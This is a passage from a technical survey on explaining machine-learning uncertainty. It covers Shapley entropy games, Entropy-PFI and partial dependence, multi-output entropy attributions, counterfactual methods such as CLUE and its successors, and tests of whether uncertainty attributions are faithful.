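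Suppose x2 is always a copy of x1, and the model's logit is simply x1. In half the data x1 is 0.5, which gives an entropy of 0.663 nats, and in the other half it is 3, which gives 0.191. The average is 0.427, so a case with x1 = 0.5 has 0.236 nats more entropy than average. In the averaged game with marginal filling-in, x1 receives the whole 0.236 and x2 receives zero, because the model ignores x2. With conditional filling-in, each receives 0.118, because either value alone is enough to identify the case as uncertain.

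Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, writes that the choice is unsettled and that the two versions measure different things. Marginal filling-in shows the effect of intervening on the model's inputs. Conditional filling-in shows which features carry information in the data as they naturally occur. In this example, an engineer who suspects a faulty sensor would want the marginal scores, since repairing the sensor behind x2 would not change the model's output. Someone deciding which quantity to measure might prefer the conditional scores, since either measurement would do.

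Marginal filling-in can create impossible inputs, such as x1 = 3 with x2 = 0.5. This is a particular problem for explanations of uncertainty, because a network's uncertainty about inputs unlike its training data can be badly wrong. Conditional filling-in avoids such inputs but requires estimating, for every coalition, how the features depend on one another. Watson and colleagues compared several ways of filling in on artificial data with four features, for which they could calculate the true scores. No method was best throughout, but most approached the true scores as the amount of data grew, and methods that modelled the dependence did better when the features were correlated.

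A variant that draws each absent feature independently of the others makes impossible inputs even more common. Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) still rated its explanations the clearest, so people's preferences are a poor guide to choosing a method.

### Tests on digits, noise and missing values

Watson and colleagues tested the averaged entropy game on images, film reviews and tables of numbers. For images, they trained networks to distinguish pairs of similar handwritten digits (1 and 7, 3 and 8, 4 and 9) and estimated uncertainty with 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. The upper loop of a 9 and the downward hook of a 7 lowered epistemic uncertainty. The odd angle of an 8 and its small bottom loop raised it. The aleatoric uncertainty scores were more mixed across the pixels.

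These maps look reasonable, but the researchers judged them by eye. They also found that pixels which raised the probability of the true digit tended to lower the epistemic uncertainty, and that this was clearer in the two-digit tasks than in a task with all ten digits. This fits the earlier result that, with two classes, a gradient map of the entropy shows the same features as a map of the probability. An entropy map may therefore add little in two-class tasks.

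The next test had a known source of uncertainty. The researchers trained boosted decision trees on four two-class datasets, including medical data on breast cancer and diabetes, then added a little random noise to one feature in the test data. The noisy values rarely fell outside the range of the training data, so a simple range check would have missed most of them. The noisy feature received large scores in all four datasets. Some were positive and others negative, so a user can look for the changed feature by the size of the scores, regardless of sign. The researchers present these results as plots and do not report how often the method identifies the right feature in a single case.

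For the third test, they modified a standard artificial benchmark named after the statistician Jerome Friedman. Of its ten features, X6 to X10 determine the mean of the outcome and X1 to X5 determine its variance. One model learned the mean from 2,000 examples, and a second learned the size of the first model's errors. On 1,000 test cases, scores for the mean clustered around zero for X1 to X5, and scores for the variance clustered around zero for X6 to X10. The method thus separated the two roles, but it did less well in the later comparison by Iversen and colleagues, which had many more features.

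Watson and colleagues provide a conformal bound to help decide whether a feature's Shapley values are close enough to zero to ignore. Conformal methods use held-out data to calculate a range that will contain a new value with a chosen probability. Their method trains the model on half the data and calculates the feature's Shapley values on the other half. With 1,000 held-out values and a target of 90%, the range leaves out roughly the 50 lowest and the 50 highest. If new cases come from the same distribution, about 90% of their Shapley values will fall within the range. This guarantee holds on average over all cases, so the values for a particular kind of case may fall outside more often.

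In the Friedman data, the ranges contained between 89.7% and 90.4% of new variance scores. The widest range for a feature that did not affect the variance was −0.05 to 0.13, while the narrowest for one that did was −0.23 to 0.30. All ten ranges include zero, so checking whether a range includes zero would not have separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. A developer has to compare the widths and decide what counts as narrow. The researchers add that a narrow range is necessary but not sufficient to show that a feature is uninformative. They also consider the bound less applicable to images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning.

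In the last test, the researchers increased the training set to 5,000 examples and deleted up to half of its entries at random. They then ranked the features by the size of their scores for the variance. With half the data missing, the AUROC was 0.682, so the method ranked a relevant feature above an irrelevant one in about 68% of pairs. The method is meant to help decide which missing values are worth obtaining, but the researchers did not test whether obtaining them reduced the uncertainty.

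### Scores for a whole dataset

Some users want to know which features affect a model's uncertainty in general. Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic variable importance for predictive uncertainty*, adapted two simpler techniques for this purpose. The first is permutation feature importance. It shuffles one feature's values among the test cases and measures how much the model's performance falls. The entropy version, Entropy-PFI, measures how much the average entropy rises instead:

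Entropy-PFI_j = average entropy with feature j shuffled − average entropy of the original data

Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, each is 2 in half the data and −2 in the other half, and the logit is x1 + x2. The logit is then either 4 or −4, and the entropy is 0.090 nats in both cases. After x2 is shuffled, the two features have opposite signs in about half the cases. The logit in those cases is 0, which raises their entropy to 0.693 and the average to 0.392. The Entropy-PFI of x2 is the increase in average entropy, 0.302. It measures how much the model's confidence depends on x2 being consistent with the other features.

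If a feature is independent of all the others, its Entropy-PFI is zero, because shuffling it produces more data from the same distribution. This is a serious limitation, since in the example where Y has mean X and variance Z², Z alone determines the uncertainty, yet its Entropy-PFI is zero. Wood and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the increase in the negative log-likelihood of the true outcomes. If this increase is large and the Entropy-PFI is zero, the feature is informative but shares no information with the others. If both are zero, the feature is probably uninformative.

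They tested the combination on artificial data in which four of ten features determined the class. When they replaced an irrelevant feature with a copy of a relevant one, the likelihood measure ranked the original lower, because the model could get the same information from the copy. Entropy-PFI ranked the original and its copy highest. A high Entropy-PFI can be a sign that the likelihood measure understates a feature's importance.

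Conditional filling-in cannot improve Entropy-PFI, because replacement values that fit the other features leave the data's distribution unchanged, and every feature then scores zero. Wood and colleagues argue that the unfamiliar combinations created by shuffling are acceptable here, because a good model should be less certain about them. But if a network is overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, features whose agreement with the others matters would score low.

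The second technique, partial dependence, sets one feature to the same value in every test case and averages the entropy. Repeating this for other values gives a curve. For Z in the example above, the curve rises by 2.2 nats between Z = 0.1 and Z = 0.9, an effect that Entropy-PFI misses. Wood and colleagues found a similar case in real data on concrete strength. The concrete's age was the most important feature for the likelihood, but its Entropy-PFI was small. The other features could not reliably predict age, which suggests that age was nearly independent of them. The partial dependence curve still showed that the uncertainty varied with age.

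In data on diabetes, the uncertainty curve peaked at a plasma glucose value of about 150. Between 100 and 170, the training data contained many people with diabetes and many without, which plausibly explains the peak. Glucose values in this range were little help in predicting the diagnosis, while very low and very high values were strongly informative.

Average curves can also mislead. In another artificial dataset, all the training points lay near the edges of a square. The average curve showed high uncertainty in the middle of each feature's range. Curves for individual cases showed that uncertainty was high there only when the other feature was also near the middle of its range, which put the point in the empty interior of the square. No original test case was as uncertain as the peak of the average curve. Anyone who uses such a curve to set a warning threshold should look at the individual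 curves as well.

### Outputs with several dependent parts

Many models predict several related quantities, and the uncertainty of the joint prediction depends on how those quantities are related. Suppose a model gives each of two power lines a 50% probability of failing in a storm. If the lines fail independently, there are four equally probable outcomes and the joint entropy is 2 bits. If they share a pylon and always fail together, there are only two and the joint entropy is 1 bit. Each line's own entropy is 1 bit in both cases. Attributing each line's entropy separately therefore gives the shared pylon a score of zero, even though sharing a pylon raises the probability that both lines fail from 25% to 50%.

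Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, proved that this limitation follows from the axioms. Any attribution for several outputs that satisfies the Shapley axioms must treat each output separately. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, avoid the limitation by making the joint entropy, a single number, the payoff of its own game. They define three games, all of which extend the averaged entropy game:

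1. The marginal game explains the entropy of each part separately.
2. The sequential game explains the entropy that remains in each part once the earlier parts are known.
3. The joint game explains the entropy of all parts together.

The joint entropy equals the sum of the sequential entropies, so by linearity a feature's joint score is the sum of its sequential scores. Subtracting the joint score from the sum of the feature's marginal scores gives a fourth quantity, the cross-component score, which measures how much the feature strengthens or weakens the dependence between the parts.

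If half the pairs of lines in the data share a pylon, the average joint entropy is 1.5 bits. For a pair that shares one, the scores of the shared pylon are:

| Game | First line | Second line | Both lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | — |
| Sequential | 0 | −0.5 | — |
| Joint | — | — | −0.5 |
| Cross-component | — | — | +0.5 |

The sequential scores depend on the order of the lines. If we take the second line first, the first line receives the −0.5. Koenen and colleagues therefore intend the method for outputs with a natural order, such as forecasts over time. The shared pylon lowers the joint uncertainty but doubles the probability of the worst outcome, so a negative joint score does not mean that the decision is safer.

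The researchers first tested the games on a formula with four features and four outputs. One feature changed only the mean, one only the variances, one both the variances and the correlations, and one only the correlations. The feature that changed only the mean received zero in every game. The feature that changed only the correlations received zero in the marginal game but had the largest negative scores in the sequential game. This confirms that the calculation behaves as intended when applied directly to the formula, but it does not test a trained model.

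They then trained a model to predict bicycle rentals in eight two-hour blocks of a day. On one weekend day, the temperature at 6 a.m. lowered the uncertainty of the whole forecast and strongly increased the dependence between the blocks. Whether it was a working day mattered a great deal for the predicted number of rentals but little for the joint uncertainty, while the reverse was true of the morning's temperature and humidity. Unlike in the gyroscope study, the features that explained the uncertainty differed from those that explained the prediction.

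The last experiment compared two forecasters of electricity use. The researchers trained DeepAR, a neural network, on the data, but used Chronos, a pretrained model, without further training. The models' average errors were almost the same, at 0.127 for DeepAR and 0.13 for Chronos, but cross-component scores made up a much larger share of the attributions for Chronos. Koenen and colleagues suggest using this share to measure how much dependence between time steps a model has learned.

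For Chronos, however, the size of the share is uncertain. The model provides only simulated forecasts, so the researchers had to estimate the entropies from samples, and their two estimators gave substantially different results. The method also requires heavy computation, with around 1.6 million simulated forecasts needed to explain a single forecast. The researchers combined 87 inputs into six groups, which gives 64 coalitions. For each coalition they drew 25 sets of values for the absent groups, and they simulated 1,000 forecasts for each completed input.

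## What change to the input would make the model certain?

Gradients, ensemble covariance and Shapley values score each feature's share of the uncertainty, but they do not show which feature values would remove it. An uncertainty counterfactual addresses this by presenting an input close to the original for which the model is markedly more certain. It is a type of counterfactual explanation, which presents an altered input that would change the model's output, such as a rejected loan application with the income at which the bank's model would have approved it.

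### Two answers for the two-feature model

At x1 = 2 and x2 = −1.5, the logit is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.663 nats. Raising the logit by 1.5 gives class A a probability of 0.88 and lowers the entropy to 0.365 nats. Lowering the logit by 2.5 instead gives class B a probability of 0.88, so the model is equally certain of the opposite decision. A search for the nearest certain input returns one classified as A because the model already leans towards A, but that leaning is not evidence that A is correct.

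Each answer is also available through either feature.

| Change | New input | Decision | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise x2 to 0 | 2, 0 | A, 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Raise x1 to 3.5 | 3.5, −1.5 | A, 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Lower x1 to −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 | B, 0.88 | 2.5 |
| Lower x2 to −4 | 2, −4 | B, 0.88 | 2.5 |

If all values in the training data lie between -3 and 3, as in the earlier example, the second and fourth inputs are outside the data. A user would learn little from them, because no training data support the model's certainty there. A useful method therefore has to find inputs that are realistic as well as close and certain.

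### Why a search in pixels produces noise

The obvious method for finding a counterfactual, following the gradient of the uncertainty downhill from the original input, usually fails with images. Suppose a linear two-class model reads an image of 784 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and gives each pixel a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. Changing one pixel by 0.05 moves the logit by only 0.0025. Changing every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the logit adds 1.96, which is enough to raise the model's confidence from 62% to 92%, even though a person would see the same image with a little noise.

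An adversarial example is an input altered in a way that changes the model's output but nothing that matters to a person. Antorán and colleagues produced one from an ambiguous handwritten digit by taking a single step along the gradient. The entropy fell, but the result looked noisy, and the step had altered pixels that are black in every image of the dataset. When they combined these steps over the whole test set, the resulting map resembled white noise.

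### How CLUE searches instead

Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE) searches only among inputs that a variational autoencoder can generate. Perez and colleagues used the same type of model for their confident baselines. For MNIST digits, the autoencoder represents each image as a point in a latent space, using 20 numbers instead of 784 pixels. It cannot generate most noise patterns from points in this space, so the search cannot reach them.

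Let z be a point in the latent space, g(z) the decoded input, x₀ the original and H the model's uncertainty. CLUE looks for the z that minimises

L(z) = H(g(z)) + d(g(z), x₀)

The distance d is a weight λ times the sum of the absolute changes in all features, which favours changing few of them. A second, optional term penalises changes in the prediction. The search has four steps:

1. Encode the original input to get a starting point z.
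2. Decode z, run the classifier on the result, and add the distance to the uncertainty.
3. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to z, through both the classifier and the decoder, and adjust z.
4. Repeat until the sum stops falling, after 35 rounds at most, and decode the final z.

The weight λ sets how far the input can move for a given reduction in uncertainty. In the two-feature model with λ = 0.1, the total is 0.663 for the original input, 0.515 for the answer at (2, 0) and 0.615 for the one at (−0.5, −1.5), so both answers improve on the original. With λ = 0.3, no change reduces uncertainty enough to offset its weighted distance, so the search returns the original input.

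The user sees the difference between the counterfactual and the original. For images, the researchers square each pixel's difference and keep its sign, so a difference of 0.8 becomes 0.64 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.01. This makes the decoder's small errors, which occur all over the image, less visible. For tables, they highlight every category that changed and every number that changed by at least 15 percentile points.

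A positive difference marks something to add, such as a stroke that would complete a digit. Ordinary attribution methods can only score what is already in the image. The earlier pixel-blurring tests did not measure whether a method could suggest a missing stroke, which may partly explain CLUE's low scores on them.

In the main experiments, Antorán and colleagues left out the penalty on changes in the prediction, so CLUE could change the predicted class. With the penalty, CLUE generally removed less uncertainty. At one intermediate setting of the penalty, the classifier made fewer errors on the MNIST counterfactuals than on the original digits, but this did not happen on the other datasets.

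### A test with a known source of data

A classifier's entropy can fall because a counterfactual resolved a real ambiguity or because it adversarially exploited a flaw in the classifier. Entropy alone cannot distinguish the two, so Antorán and colleagues created data whose true uncertainty they could calculate. They trained a generative model on a real dataset, including its labels, and treated it as the ground truth. They then trained the classifier and CLUE's autoencoder on artificial data drawn from this model. After generating counterfactuals for uncertain artificial cases, they used the original generative model to calculate how uncertain the counterfactuals' labels were. An adversarial change to the input should not affect that uncertainty.

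This measures aleatoric uncertainty directly. Epistemic uncertainty belongs to the classifier, so the researchers used the fall in its prediction error as a substitute.

They compared CLUE with two baselines. Local sensitivity takes one step along the gradient. U-FIDO replaces selected features with the values that a generative model expects given the other features. A method can remove more uncertainty by making larger changes, so they tried many settings of each method and scored its best trade-off between uncertainty removed and size of change, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The datasets cover law students' performance (LSAT), reoffending (COMPAS), red wine quality, credit card defaults and handwritten digits. Each table cell gives the epistemic score, then the aleatoric one.

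| Dataset | Local sensitivity | CLUE | U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 0.70, 0.67 | 0.52, 0.64 | 0.36, 0.51 |
| COMPAS | 0.71, 0.13 | 0.71, 0.18 | 0.71, 0.31 |
| Wine | 0.69, 0.03 | 0.01, 0.14 | 0.22, 0.02 |
| Credit | 0.63, 0.50 | 0.52, 0.29 | 0.45, 0.63 |
| MNIST | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.26, 0.27 | 0.38, 0.50 |

CLUE was best in four of the ten comparisons and tied in one, while U-FIDO was also best in four. CLUE's advantage was consistent only for the digits, which have by far the most features. In a second comparison, the researchers scored how realistic the counterfactuals were instead of how small the changes were. They counted eight wins for CLUE, but their published scores show six wins and a tie.

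They repeated the comparison on the real data, using distance to the nearest training example to measure realism. On MNIST, CLUE and the gradient step removed about the same amount of entropy (0.63 and 0.60), but CLUE's digits were much closer to real ones (4.4 against 6.9). On the credit data, the gradient step removed more entropy than CLUE on average (0.22 against 0.15) and also stayed closer to the training data. Searching through a generator therefore clearly helps for images, but less reliably for tables.

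The test may also favour CLUE, because the generative model used as the ground truth is a type of variational autoencoder, and CLUE uses one too. Antorán and colleagues reply that such models are flexible enough to impose little structure of their own, and that U-FIDO, which also uses one, would benefit equally. The gradient step uses no generator, so it would not share that benefit.

### Three successors

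CLUE returns one answer, which depends largely on where its search starts. In the two-feature model, the entropy rises to 0.693 as the logit falls from 0.5 to zero, so a downhill search from the original input never reaches class B. Antorán and colleagues had suggested running CLUE several times with random noise added to the starting point. In *δ-CLUE*, Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021) instead chose random starting points within a distance δ of the original input's encoding and moved any search that left this region back to its edge.

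δ-CLUE was tested on the eight most uncertain digits in the MNIST test set. With a small δ, the 100 searches run on each digit typically all ended in the same class. A larger δ reached more classes and lower uncertainty, but the counterfactuals were less like the original. One uncertain 7 had both a clear 7 and a clear 9 nearby. A set of counterfactuals like this shows the user which classes compete and how far the input is from a clear example of each.

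Many of the 100 answers were near-duplicates, however, and even 100 searches could miss a class. In *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), Ley, Bhatt and Weller proposed ∇-CLUE, which searches for k answers at once and adds a reward for differences between them. The reward is the determinant of a table with the entries 1 / (1 + distance between answers i and j). For two answers at a distance D, this is

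1 − 1 / (1 + D)²

The diversity measure is zero for identical answers, 0.17 for answers 0.1 apart, and 0.96 for the two realistic answers in the two-feature model, which are 4 apart. In tests with ten answers per input, a stronger reward increased diversity by almost every other measure too, but it also slightly raised uncertainty. ∇-CLUE also needed fewer answers than δ-CLUE for the same diversity. The result depends on the form of the reward, though. Diversity fell when the researchers searched for the answers one after another, with a simple penalty for being near an earlier one.

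GLAM-CLUE, from the same paper, is faster than CLUE, which has to run the classifier again at every step and took 4.68 seconds per digit on average. GLAM-CLUE learns one shift in latent space for a whole group, for example from uncertain 4s to certain 4s, and applies it to any new member. This took 0.024 seconds per digit, about 200 times faster, and the speedup on the credit data was similar. Learning the shift took 17.6 seconds, so GLAM-CLUE saves time from the fourth explanation onwards. Learning the shift from existing CLUE answers worked better, but those answers take extra time to produce.

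The GLAM-CLUE counterfactuals were comparable in quality to CLUE's, and they kept the class more often. GLAM-CLUE turned 98% of the uncertain 4s into certain 4s, compared with 87% for CLUE. But choosing the right shift requires knowing that the digit is a 4, which is often what is in doubt. Ley and colleagues suggest trying the shifts for several classes and keeping the best result. A single shift also describes what a group of uncertain inputs has in common, so it can miss what is unusual about one of them. It fails altogether if the uncertain inputs lie on different sides of the certain ones, because they would have to move in different directions.

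### Counterfactuals without a generator

In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) use an ensemble instead of a generative model to keep the counterfactual realistic. They reason that epistemic uncertainty is low near the training data, so an input where it is low should look realistic. Low aleatoric uncertainty should mean that the input is not a borderline case. The objective doesn't need a separate term for either uncertainty, because the two add up to the total entropy, which is zero if the ensemble's average probability for the chosen class reaches 1. Both uncertainties are then zero as well.

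The user picks a target class. The algorithm then finds the feature with the largest effect on that class's probability, changes it by a fixed step, and repeats this until the ensemble is confident enough. The procedure comes from JSMA, an adversarial attack. Schut and colleagues expected the ensemble to prevent adversarial results, and they also trained its members on adversarial examples to make them less sensitive to noise.

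They measured realism with two autoencoders, one trained only on the target class and the other only on the original class. The score divides the first autoencoder's error in reconstructing the counterfactual by the second's, so a lower score means a more realistic counterfactual. The table compares their method with the original attack and with a 2019 method by Van Looveren and Klaise, which uses an autoencoder to steer the search towards a typical member of the target class. Each cell gives the realism score, then the size of the change.

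| Method | MNIST | Breast cancer | Boston housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues | 0.98, 38.3 | 0.89, 2.57 | 0.85, 1.47 |
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 1.12, 47.7 | 2.81, 1.27 | 2.55, 0.73 |
| JSMA attack | 1.11, 14.4 | 1.06, 1.23 | 1.50, 0.72 |

The new method had the best realism score on all three datasets, but on the two tabular datasets its changes were about twice as large as those of the other methods. The comparison did not include CLUE. Realism improved as the ensemble grew to about ten members, then levelled off. Because the method changes individual pixels, the digits it produces have rougher strokes than real ones.

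Without a generator, only disagreement among the ensemble's members can keep the search away from unfamiliar inputs. The earlier ensemble, whose members weight x1 by 1.1 and 0.9, gives class A an average probability of 0.876 at (3.5, −1.5), outside the training range, and 0.879 at (2, 0), inside it. These probabilities are nearly equal, so the search might return either input.

### Building counterfactuals from the two kinds of uncertainty

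Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, take the idea further. Researchers have drawn up a long list of properties that a good counterfactual should have, and they usually measure each with its own formula. Sokol and colleagues restate most of them as conditions on uncertainty:

| Property | Condition on the counterfactual |
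|---|---|
| Plausible (the case could occur) | Low epistemic uncertainty at the point |
| Connected (similar known cases support it) | Low epistemic uncertainty in the area around it |
| Discriminative (not a borderline case) | Low aleatoric uncertainty |
| Robust (it survives retraining on new data) | Low total uncertainty in the area around it |

The conditions on the surrounding area exclude a point that is certain itself but next to a region where the ensemble disagrees. The algorithm samples inputs around the current candidate and averages over them. At first, it raises the probability of the target class while keeping epistemic uncertainty low. Once that probability reaches 0.5, it also reduces aleatoric uncertainty. Reducing aleatoric uncertainty from the start would conflict with raising the target class's probability, because the path to another class has to cross the decision boundary,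 where aleatoric uncertainty is high.

The researchers compared the algorithm with CLUE and three methods that ignore uncertainty, using an ensemble of 20 networks on nine datasets of numeric features. The version based on uncertainty alone reached the target class and avoided borderline cases better than the other methods. But its counterfactuals were too far from the original inputs and did poorly on plausibility, which the researchers measured partly by distance. Adding an ordinary distance term corrected much of this and made the method competitive overall. CLUE failed to find any counterfactual on some datasets.

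One limitation of the proposal is that it needs a distance term, because low uncertainty does not make an input similar to the original. The conditions are also only as reliable as the uncertainty estimates they use. Sokol and colleagues point out that a linear model is more certain the farther an input lies from the decision boundary, even where there are no data. For such a model, a counterfactual that meets the conditions for plausibility could be an extreme input.

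Both this method and that of Schut and colleagues require a target class, because they are meant to explain decisions. To find what would make a model more certain of its current prediction, one would set the predicted class as the target. Someone who does not know which class is right would have to run the search for each class, whereas CLUE does not require a target.

### What the answer owes to the generator

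Schut and colleagues object that in methods like CLUE, the generative model produces the counterfactual, which therefore inherits the model's faults, such as the blur typical of variational autoencoders. Experiments by Antorán and colleagues support this. When they encoded and decoded uncertain digits with a small autoencoder, the entropy fell considerably even without any search. The autoencoder had replaced unusual strokes with ordinary ones. CLUE's map then marked whatever the autoencoder could not reproduce, whether or not the classifier was unsure about it.

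A generator trained only on faces without glasses will remove the glasses from every face, and the map will highlight them even if glasses don't make the classifier uncertain. A user can check for this by encoding and decoding the original image before the search begins. If the classifier's entropy is already much lower on the reconstruction than on the original, the explanation reflects the generator more than the classifier.

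Antorán and colleagues' remedy is a larger generator, which preserved more of the original uncertainty and led to smaller, more relevant changes. The generator can learn from unlabelled data, so a shortage of labelled examples need not limit it as it does the classifier. It will still be weak on kinds of input missing from both its own training data and the classifier's. Measures of diversity do not detect the problem, since Ley and colleagues found that autoencoders with fewer latent numbers gave more diverse answers because they reproduced the originals badly.

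### Choosing among many good answers

Even with a perfect generator, several different changes can make the model certain. Antorán and colleagues describe a woman over 45 in the reoffending data who has a felony charge and one prior conviction. The model would be certain if the charge were a misdemeanour and she had no prior conviction, or if she were a man between 25 and 45 with the same charge and conviction. A user who saw only one of these changes would attribute the uncertainty to either her criminal record or her age and sex.

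The usual reply is to show several answers, and Sokol and colleagues consider the search for a single best explanation undesirable in itself. A set of answers is more informative when it includes more than one class. If every nearby certain input belonged to class A, the case would look like an imperfect A. If some belonged to B, as in the two-feature model, the evidence supports two decisions, and the user should not rely on the model's present one. But the number of classes found depends on how far the method searches. Ley and colleagues note that with no limit on distance, one can find a confident example of any class.

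### Changes that are impossible in the world

The woman in the example cannot become a younger man. Schut and colleagues let the user lock features that cannot change, but someone must first identify them. Sokol and colleagues likewise expect people to mark which features can change and in which direction, because ordinary data do not show this.

Locking a feature helps someone who wants to know what to do, but it can mislead someone who wants to know whether to trust a decision. If x1 in the two-feature model is a person's age, locking it leaves x2 = 0 as the only realistic answer of the four, and that answer confirms class A. Locking removes the equally confident answer for class B, although the uncertainty about the case has not changed.

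Even a possible change may not have the effect the counterfactual suggests. None of these methods models cause and effect, and Antorán and colleagues say that theirs makes no causal assumptions. Suppose a diagnostic model would be certain that a patient is healthy if her temperature were normal. A drug that lowers her temperature would make the model certain without curing her. Sokol and colleagues reply that building a causal model is often infeasible, and that conditions such as plausibility can partly take its place. Plausibility would not help in this example, because patients with a normal temperature are common in the data.

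A doctor can more safely use the counterfactual as a guide to what to check. If the temperature reading might be wrong, measuring it again could settle the diagnosis. If the reading is correct, the patient has conflicting signs, and the doctor needs other evidence to decide between the diagnoses.

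## Do these methods find the real source of the uncertainty?

When an explanation attributes a model's uncertainty to a patient's temperature, a doctor might take the temperature again. The doctor is then assuming that the model's uncertainty estimate depended on the temperature, and that the temperature is what makes the case hard to judge. An attribution is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's estimate depends on. Identifying the true cause of the doubt is a separate standard.

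An attribution can be faithful to how a network computes its uncertainty and still identify the wrong cause. Suppose a faulty machine makes one laboratory's blood tests unreliable, and all the samples it analyses come from the same postcode. A network could learn to predict a high variance from the postcode alone. Attributing the uncertainty to the postcode would then be faithful, but the remedy is to repair the machine. Researchers use different tests for whether an attribution is faithful and whether it identifies the real cause.

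| Test | What the researchers do | Standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | Replace the highest-scoring features in turn | Faithfulness | The replacements can create unfamiliar inputs |
| Blurring | Blur the highest-scoring pixels in turn | Faithfulness | The blur can add uncertainty of its own |
| Injected noise | Add noise that depends on chosen features | True cause | The model may not have learned the noise |
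| Withheld features | Leave a feature out of the training data | True cause | The ensemble may not disagree about the feature |

### Why flipping and blurring can mislead

Feature flipping assumes that removing the source of uncertainty reduces it. But the value that replaces a feature can itself add uncertainty. Suppose one member of an ensemble outputs 2x1 and the other outputs 2x2, and x2 equals x1 throughout the training data. The variance of the outputs is (x1 − x2)², which is zero for every training input. If we change x1 from 1 to −1 and leave x2 at 1, the variance rises to 4, because this combination never occurs in the training data.

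Bley and colleagues reduced this problem by drawing replacement values that fit the remaining features. In the example, the replacement for x1 would be 1 again, so nothing would change. This avoids the impossible input, but it cannot show which of two duplicated features a model uses.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a given kind of change to the input and the model was trained to handle inputs changed in that way. Masking features is therefore a valid test only if the model was trained on masked inputs. Similarly, a blurring test is not valid for a network trained only on sharp photographs.

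Wang and colleagues reported medians in their blurring test because blurring may make some images out-of-distribution. Their curve records the largest fall in uncertainty so far, so it doesn't show any later rise. If successive blurs change the uncertainty from 0.66 to 0.50 and then to 0.90, the curve still ends at a 24% fall, although the uncertainty is 36% higher than at the start.

A method's rank also depends on how the results are summarized. Blur integrated gradients came second on average when methods were ranked by the largest fall in uncertainty, behind Wang and colleagues' own method, but they tied with the plain gradient when ranked by the area under the curve, behind four other methods including ordinary integrated gradients.

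Removing features and keeping them can also lead to different conclusions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common tests for predictions. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output drops after removing the top features, and sufficiency measures how far it drops after keeping only those features. In the earlier two-feature model at x1 = 2 and x2 = −1.5, removing x2 lowers the entropy, which suggests that x2 is the source of the uncertainty. But keeping only x2 also lowers the entropy, because the uncertainty comes from the conflict between the two features.

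### Tests with a known cause

Researchers can check an attribution against the true cause of the uncertainty only if they know that cause, so they usually create it themselves. A good score requires that the model has learned the cause and that the attribution is faithful to the model, and researchers can't tell from a poor score alone which condition failed.

Iversen and colleagues added five noise features to three real datasets and measured how many of them appeared among each case's top five scores. On the red wine data with a simple noise formula, Shapley values for the variance output found 85% of the noise features, while the method of Watson and colleagues found 41%. Iversen and colleagues then used a more complicated formula, but copied each training example 50 times and drew new noise for each copy. The scores rose to 90% and 72%. The larger training set probably explains the improvement,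 since the formula had changed in a way that should have made the task harder. The 41% may partly reflect a model that had not yet learned the noise. The two methods also explained different models, a neural network and a set of decision trees, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the attributions.

The same study shows how a faithfulness test can miss errors in individual explanations. On artificial data, randomly changing the top three features weakened the link between predicted variance and actual error by about the same amount for integrated gradients, relevance propagation and Shapley values (0.15 to 0.17). Yet in individual cases, Shapley values found almost twice as many of the noise features as integrated gradients. The test missed this difference because it used the features with the highest average scores, and all three methods rank those well.

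### Eight metrics for uncertainty attributions

Schiller and colleagues wanted to replace this mixture of tests with a common set. They started from Co-12, a list of twelve desirable properties for explanations of predictions, and adapted four of them to uncertainty. They left out the other eight because these require users or a specific application, or are hard to define for uncertainty. They added a fifth property of their own, conveyance, and measured the five with eight metrics:

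- Correctness is faithfulness to the model. The metric is feature flipping, with resampled values for tables and blurring for images.
- Consistency means that the same input gets the same explanation. The researchers repeated each explanation with different random seeds and measured repeatability in two ways, by cosine similarity and by rank correlation.
- Continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Relative input stability divides the relative change in the scores by the relative change in the input and takes the largest result. It uses only small changes that leave the uncertainty about the same.
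- Compactness means that few features carry most of the score. The complexity metric is the entropy of the scores, which is zero if one feature has the whole score and log n if all n features share it equally.
- Conveyance means that uncertainty in a feature reaches that feature's score. Relative rank improvement measures how far a feature rises in the ranking when its value becomes abnormal. Uncertainty conveyance similarity, which also has a cosine and a rank version, compares the scores with a mathematical approximation of them.

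They used two datasets, Wine Quality (11 numeric features) and MNIST. For each, they split the data into five folds, trained on four at a time and explained 100 test samples from the remaining one. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and with Monte Carlo dropconnect, which switches off random weights instead of units. They took all the attributions from the diagonal of the covariance matrix, as described under "How can disagreement within an ensemble be traced to features?"

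The researchers combined this scheme with several attribution methods. Two of these, Shapley value sampling and LIME, rely on random sampling. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs for random variations of an input. The covariance scheme counts sampling error as disagreement between ensemble members, so the researchers expected both methods to do badly. The table gives the Wine Quality results with Monte Carlo dropout.

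| Metric | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Shapley sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping (lower is better) | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Repeatability, cosine (higher) | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability, rank (higher) | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Relative input stability (lower) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
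| Complexity (lower) | 1.722 | 1.704 | 1.695 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
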